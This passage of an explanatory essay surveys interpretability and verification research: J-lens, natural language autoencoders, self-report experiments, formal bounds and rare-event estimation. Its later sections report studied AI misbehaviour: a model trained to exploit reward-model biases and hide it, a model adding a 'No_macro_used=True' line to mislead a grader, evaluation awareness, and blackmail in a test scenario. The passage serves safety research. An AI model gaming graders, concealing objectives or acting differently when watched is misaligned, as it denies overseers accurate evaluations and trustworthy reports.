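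The output is a list of single tokens, which contains much less information than a rule. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Concepts without a one-token name may be split up or missing. The lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless.

### How much of the computation has words

J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of a model's activations that a small number of J-lens directions can express. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Even when the researchers isolated the vector for a single concept, only 6% to 7% of its variance was in the J-space.

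Variance is a poor measure of importance, though. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Replacing the J-space part of the item's vector with that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder, at the same strength, did so in 5%.

Other tasks hardly use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage whose lines are all about the same length, it breaks its own lines in roughly the right place. In one such passage, the J-lens found no numbers while the model did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, the J-lens found numbers at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65.

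When asked about the length, the model put the count into a form that it doesn't use for breaking lines. Its answer was correct, but it reached that answer by a different process from the one it uses to break lines. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's rules by asking about them.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice tests and on classifying text as positive or negative barely changed. Anthropic's summary is that the J-space "is not involved in most of what a language model does".

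We can't calculate from these results a single percentage for how much of the computation can be put into words. The 10% figure may be too low, because the J-lens misses concepts that take several words to express. But the line-break experiment suggests that some rules operate without a verbal form, and the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

### Descriptions in sentences

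Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a second prompt that gets a language model to describe it. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations where an earlier instruction determines the correct answer. For example, if the instruction was to bring up quantum mechanics, researchers can save an activation from later in the conversation and check whether the trained model identifies the topic.

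The describing model can also guess its answer from the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained question-answering models of this kind and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. One model, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

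A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the copy.

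The finished NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variance, meaning their squared error was 20% to 40% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation.

This score doesn't reward truth or readability, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries of text. Later they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the models probably weren't using a code that depended on exact wording.

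The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

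These checks work because readers can compare a claim about the passage with the passage itself. They have no such reference for claims about a model's internal reasoning, such as whether it was secretly planning something, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

A better test of such claims is to change the description and observe how the model behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

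That result could mean only that adding "mouse" to an activation makes the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that doesn't name the answer. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a system message contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

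### Tests with a planted objective

Researchers can also train a model to follow a hidden rule and test whether a method can detect it. Marks and colleagues did this with a model that exploits supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The version used to test NLAs was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

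When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with this objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with it. An investigator would have to notice those two words among others such as "assistant" and "chat", and they don't reveal that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

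NLA descriptions were more specific and sometimes named the Oxford study. Without seeing the model's training data, AI agents using an NLA could discover why the model behaved as it did, which agents using sparse autoencoders could not reliably do. But the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviours the agents found.

The NLA may have drawn on memory as well as activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so it had also learned about the invented paper and could have mentioned it from memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Using a verbalizer that had never learned about the paper would be a useful further test.

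### Asking a model what it has learned

The other approach is to ask the model under study. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on pairs of inputs and outputs without stating the function that connects them. For the function 3x + 1, the training texts would contain pairs such as 2 and 7, or 5 and 16. The researchers then asked the models what the function was, without giving examples in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning. The models could sometimes define the function, and could also work backwards from an output to its input. Models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

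This is close to what we want, since the rule was in the weights and the model put it into words. But the results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated rules. A correct definition also doesn't establish how the model calculates its answers. The model might calculate them with a collection of rough heuristics and name the function with a separate mechanism, much as Claude describes carrying the 1 when its internal features indicate another method. One way to check is to look at the model's mistakes. If it defines the function as 3x + 1 but outputs 32 for an input of 10, the definition doesn't explain that answer.

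Jan Betley and colleagues extended the idea from functions to behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of risky economic choices or of code with security flaws, without including any description of the behaviour. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, or their code as insecure. Because the researchers planted these rules, they knew the correct descriptions. However, a short label like "risk-seeking" is much easier to get right than a rule with exceptions.

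*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, tests whether a model uses special knowledge of itself or makes an inference that any other model could make. Suppose we want to predict whether model A's answer to a new question will be an even number. We train both A and another model, B, on the same examples of A's behaviour, then test them on questions they haven't seen. A model trained to predict itself did better than other models trained on the same data, and it adjusted its predictions after the researchers changed its behaviour. This is good evidence of some self-knowledge, but predicting its own behaviour is different from knowing the mechanism that produces it.

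In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested self-reports more directly. They told the model that someone might have inserted a thought, added a J-lens direction such as "lightning" to its activations while it read the prompt, and asked what it had detected. The model named the inserted concept in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when the researchers switched off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, chosen because they pass J-space content between tokens. However, the researchers had started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the test measures whether the model can name the concept, not whether it would notice the insertion on its own.

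In another experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. They computed the training penalty only on those reflections. On tasks where nobody interrupted, its average dishonesty score on one test still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. Removing the J-lens directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22, undoing most of the improvement. On a second test, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement. What a model is ready to say about a situation can therefore affect how it acts, even if it never says it.

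### Use before release

Anthropic used NLAs when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The Mythos system card, a report that accompanies a model's release, includes a case from training in which the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although nothing in the model's written output mentioned one. For the same card, Anthropic also used a linear probe to detect whether Mythos recognised that it was being tested, according to Astral Codex Ten.

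If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. To check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its internal states at 50 random tokens from each transcript. They flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

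These percentages are not estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test, because with 50 chances per transcript, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own written reasoning did. Steering experiments gave better evidence that the measure tracks something real. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away.

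Gurnee and colleagues found that this kind of recognition can affect behaviour. In a similar blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After they removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13.

The clearest success of the NLA descriptions in the Opus 4.6 assessment was helping to explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model began its reply, and before the message contained any plausible clue. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

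Reading every activation with an NLA is impractical because it writes about 500 tokens for each one. A 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens of description for a single layer. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step, so it takes little enough compute that researchers can scan many transcripts with it and select a few for closer study.

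## What can be bounded or proved

Two calculations showed that the house equation predicts a price between 10,000 and 450,000 for every home within the permitted ranges. We can pass ranges of inputs through a neural network in the same way, but the resulting limits tend to get looser with every layer.

Interval propagation gives valid bounds on a network's output, but they can be loose because the method doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. In the two-neuron network that computes |x1 − x2|, with both inputs between 0 and 10, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 10. The method therefore gives an upper bound of 20 for their sum, although the network's highest output is 10. Reaching 20 would require both neurons to output 10 at once, which is impossible because x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2.

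We can find the exact limit by treating each linear region separately, because only one neuron is on in each and it outputs at most 10. Many formal verifiers, programs that prove properties of a network, work like this. They start with a rough bound and, if it is too loose, split the problem according to whether a chosen neuron is on or off. Each split can double the number of cases.

### Lipschitz bounds

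Another kind of limit is on how fast the output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than K times that amount. For a home of fixed age, the house equation's constant is 2,000 per square metre. When one function feeds into another, we can multiply their constants to get a limit for the combined function.

Suppose that when the residual stream changes, what each transformer layer adds to it changes by no more than the same amount. A difference between two inputs can then at most double in each layer, so GPT-3's 96 layers can multiply it by at most 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. This bound would allow a change of one billionth in the stream to move a token's score by 8 × 10^19 points, so it doesn't rule out any output. It is so high because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same difference as much as possible.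 In many models adjacent layers partly cancel each other, which multiplying the layers' separate limits doesn't account for.

Even the assumption about single layers can fail. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each token is a single number, the head's weights all equal 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. At the token 0, the head attends equally to all three and outputs their average, 0. If we raise that token slightly, attention shifts towards 10, and the output rises by about 67 times as much as the token did. With 100 and −100 as the other tokens, the factor is about 6,667, and it grows without limit as those tokens move further apart.

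Attention layers in real models receive bounded inputs, because the vocabulary is finite and the model rescales the stream before each attention layer. On bounded inputs, attention has a Lipschitz constant, but it depends on the permitted range and can also depend on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives an upper limit on this constant that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 128 to 2,048 tokens raises the limit fourfold. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, the measured values grew more slowly, at a rate that would only double them over the same range. But the paper also constructs inputs for which the values grow as fast as the limit, so a guarantee for every input can't use the slower rate.

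### What verifiers can handle

Formal verification gives much tighter bounds than these, mostly because it proves narrower claims. According to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), most of this work proves local robustness. A typical proof shows that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from one particular photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and each photograph needs a separate proof.

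α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won the field's annual competition several times, can handle such questions for image networks with millions of parameters. The competition's 2022 round included a network with about 138 million parameters. GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger, and Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times larger. Local questions are also less useful for text, because a harmful request needn't be a slight variation on a harmless one.

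### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues tried to derive guarantees that cover all of a model's inputs from an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters, calculated from its dimensions. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

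The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 11, 5, about 73% of the attention goes to 12, 21% to 11 and 6% to 10, so the model should answer 12.

The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. Gross and colleagues used the explanation to find shorter ones, 102 strategies in all, and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. These are some of the results, averaged over the models:

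| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input. It relies on the fact that the head only mixes the tokens it attends to. For example, if the model outputs 50 for both (20, 50, 20, 40) and (30, 50, 30, 40), it must also output 50 for (20, 50, 30, 40). Roughly speaking, the proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

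The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that the attention a number receives depends mainly on its size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them.

The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to its most damaging value. This is like an ablation, but with the worst possible replacement instead of zero or an average. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. This kind of proof avoids that problem because a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

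Assuming the worst separately for each part can make a guarantee much weaker than it needs to be. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. When y is 1 the parts are 0 and 10, and when y is 2 they are 10 and 0. The score is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part only guarantees a score of at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both cases, the second is 0, and the guarantee is 10. In the table, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy without a noticeable change in length.

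Gross and colleagues found that better understanding went with shorter proofs. They measured understanding by counting the numbers that someone would still have to determine by observation if the explanation were correct, with a lower count meaning better understanding. The count was about 2^30 for the check of every input, 2^14 for the cubic proof and 2^12 to 2^13 for the shorter ones. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple account more closely. We could therefore use the guarantee to grade an explanation, which we couldn't do with only a plausible description in words.

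However, these guarantees are about average accuracy, so they don't show which inputs are safe. An accuracy of 95.3% on 16.8 million inputs allows almost 790,000 wrong answers. If only one input were dangerous, the only proof in the table that could rule out failure on it is the check of every input.

### The problem of unexplained noise

The main obstacle to longer calculations is small errors that nobody can explain. In these models, the table that determines attention is the product of four matrices. A single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", describes this product very well and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

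The gap between the typical error and the error a proof must allow for would be much larger in a language model. Suppose our explanation of each of GPT-3's 4,718,592 neurons misstates the neuron's effect on a token's score by 0.001, randomly too high or too low. These errors would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 2.2 points. But a proof that doesn't use the directions of the errors has to allow for all of them being in the same direction, which would add up to 4,719 points.

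Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even a correct account of a model's main mechanisms might not lead to a useful proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs project, is trying to develop estimates of this kind. In the example with GPT-3's neurons, an estimate could treat the errors as unrelated and use 2.2 points instead of 4,719.

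ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a model's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the model's structure that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if we were wrong about independence and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

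ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations behind its estimates. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it. If ARC succeeded, we could estimate what a model does without being able to read its rules. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

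In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a model ranks a particular token first on random inputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as Python code or Spanish words. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

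Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the samples, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model outputs a token only when the input contains a word that occurs once in a million inputs. We can put the word in half of our samples and count each success as 2 in a million, so the average over all samples is one in a million. Another method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

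Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the recombination method also beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

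*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely.

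Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be treated as nine steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. Under a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. Under the measure Wu and Hilton used, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low but only 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, so a method that overestimates can score better.

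Someone checking a model for catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates for the same reason. Still, none of these methods guarantees an upper bound on the true probability, even when it tends to overestimate.

### Beating random sampling

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any inputs.

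If a single neuron's total input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, calculus gives an average ReLU output of 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers, the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the algorithm tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders cover the averages, the variances and how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. At each layer, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights.

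Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small target error and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

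Mechanistic estimation did even better on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities that were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. It often took longer to run than sampling, though, because the researchers hadn't optimised it for real hardware.

The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained.

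ARC regards an explanation of a trained model as a way to estimate the model's loss from its structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a set of small trained models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing this standard. According to the LessWrong copy of ARC's post, the field isn't close to fully understanding these models in this sense. ARC thinks explaining models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions.

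### Why exact answers can be hard to compute

Better methods may tighten these bounds, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can be both fast and exact for every network. To see why, we can build a network that represents a logic formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x1 or x2 or x3", a neuron computes

ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

which is 1 if all three inputs are false and 0 otherwise. For "not x2", we replace x2 with 1 − x2. A final neuron computes ReLU(1 − the number of false clauses), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 if any is false.

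The highest output of this network is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Finding the exact upper bound therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. With three variables per clause, this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Kim and colleagues cite a similar result for Lipschitz constants, which are NP-hard to compute exactly even for networks without attention.

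In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared different kinds of model whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose answer is yes or no. One question was how few inputs must change to reverse a model's answer. Suppose a linear model approves a loan if 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 is more than 2.5, and x1 and x2 are 1 while x3 is 0. Changing x1 alone reverses the answer, because it lowers the total from 5 to 2. In a linear model, we can always find the smallest number of changes by ranking the inputs by how far changing each would move the total toward the threshold. For neural networks with several layers, deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete.

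A harder problem is finding the smallest set of inputs that determines the answer regardless of the other inputs. This is still easy for linear models, but for neural networks it is harder than the NP-complete problems, under standard assumptions. Counting how many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to approval is hard for both, although fast approximations exist for linear models.

Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many circuit-search problems, such as finding the smallest circuit that preserves an output, are intractable for MLPs. Many stay intractable even if we limit certain features of the network or circuit, or accept an approximate answer.

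Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious goals are achievable. For example, a program could keep deleting parts of a network until removing any one of the remaining parts would change its answer to a single prompt. For GPT-3, which has 9,312 heads and MLP layers, this would take at most about 43 million runs, while the number of possible circuits has 2,804 digits. But the resulting circuit might be much larger than the smallest one that gives the same answer.

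All these results concern the worst case, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that trained language models are among them. Solvers for logic formulas regularly handle industrial problems with millions of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Training might likewise produce networks with enough structure to make the analysis manageable, as it did in the network for modular addition. But no theorem guarantees this, and a model could also learn something like SHA-256, whose individual steps are easy to follow but whose inputs are practically impossible to recover from its outputs.

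### Bounds from sampling

Testing on independent inputs can bound the failure rate of a model of any size, because the bound doesn't depend on the model's structure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 10,000 inputs is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, the same limit as for surrogate rules.

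At that rate, a billion uses could still produce 300,000 failures. If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests. For rarer events, Wu and Hilton note that sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20 unless the number of samples is enormous.

The limit also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of the test inputs. A test with 10,000 inputs would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If users then discover the weakness and these requests rise to 1 in 100, the model will fail on 1% of uses. Testing also underestimates the failure rate in use if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.
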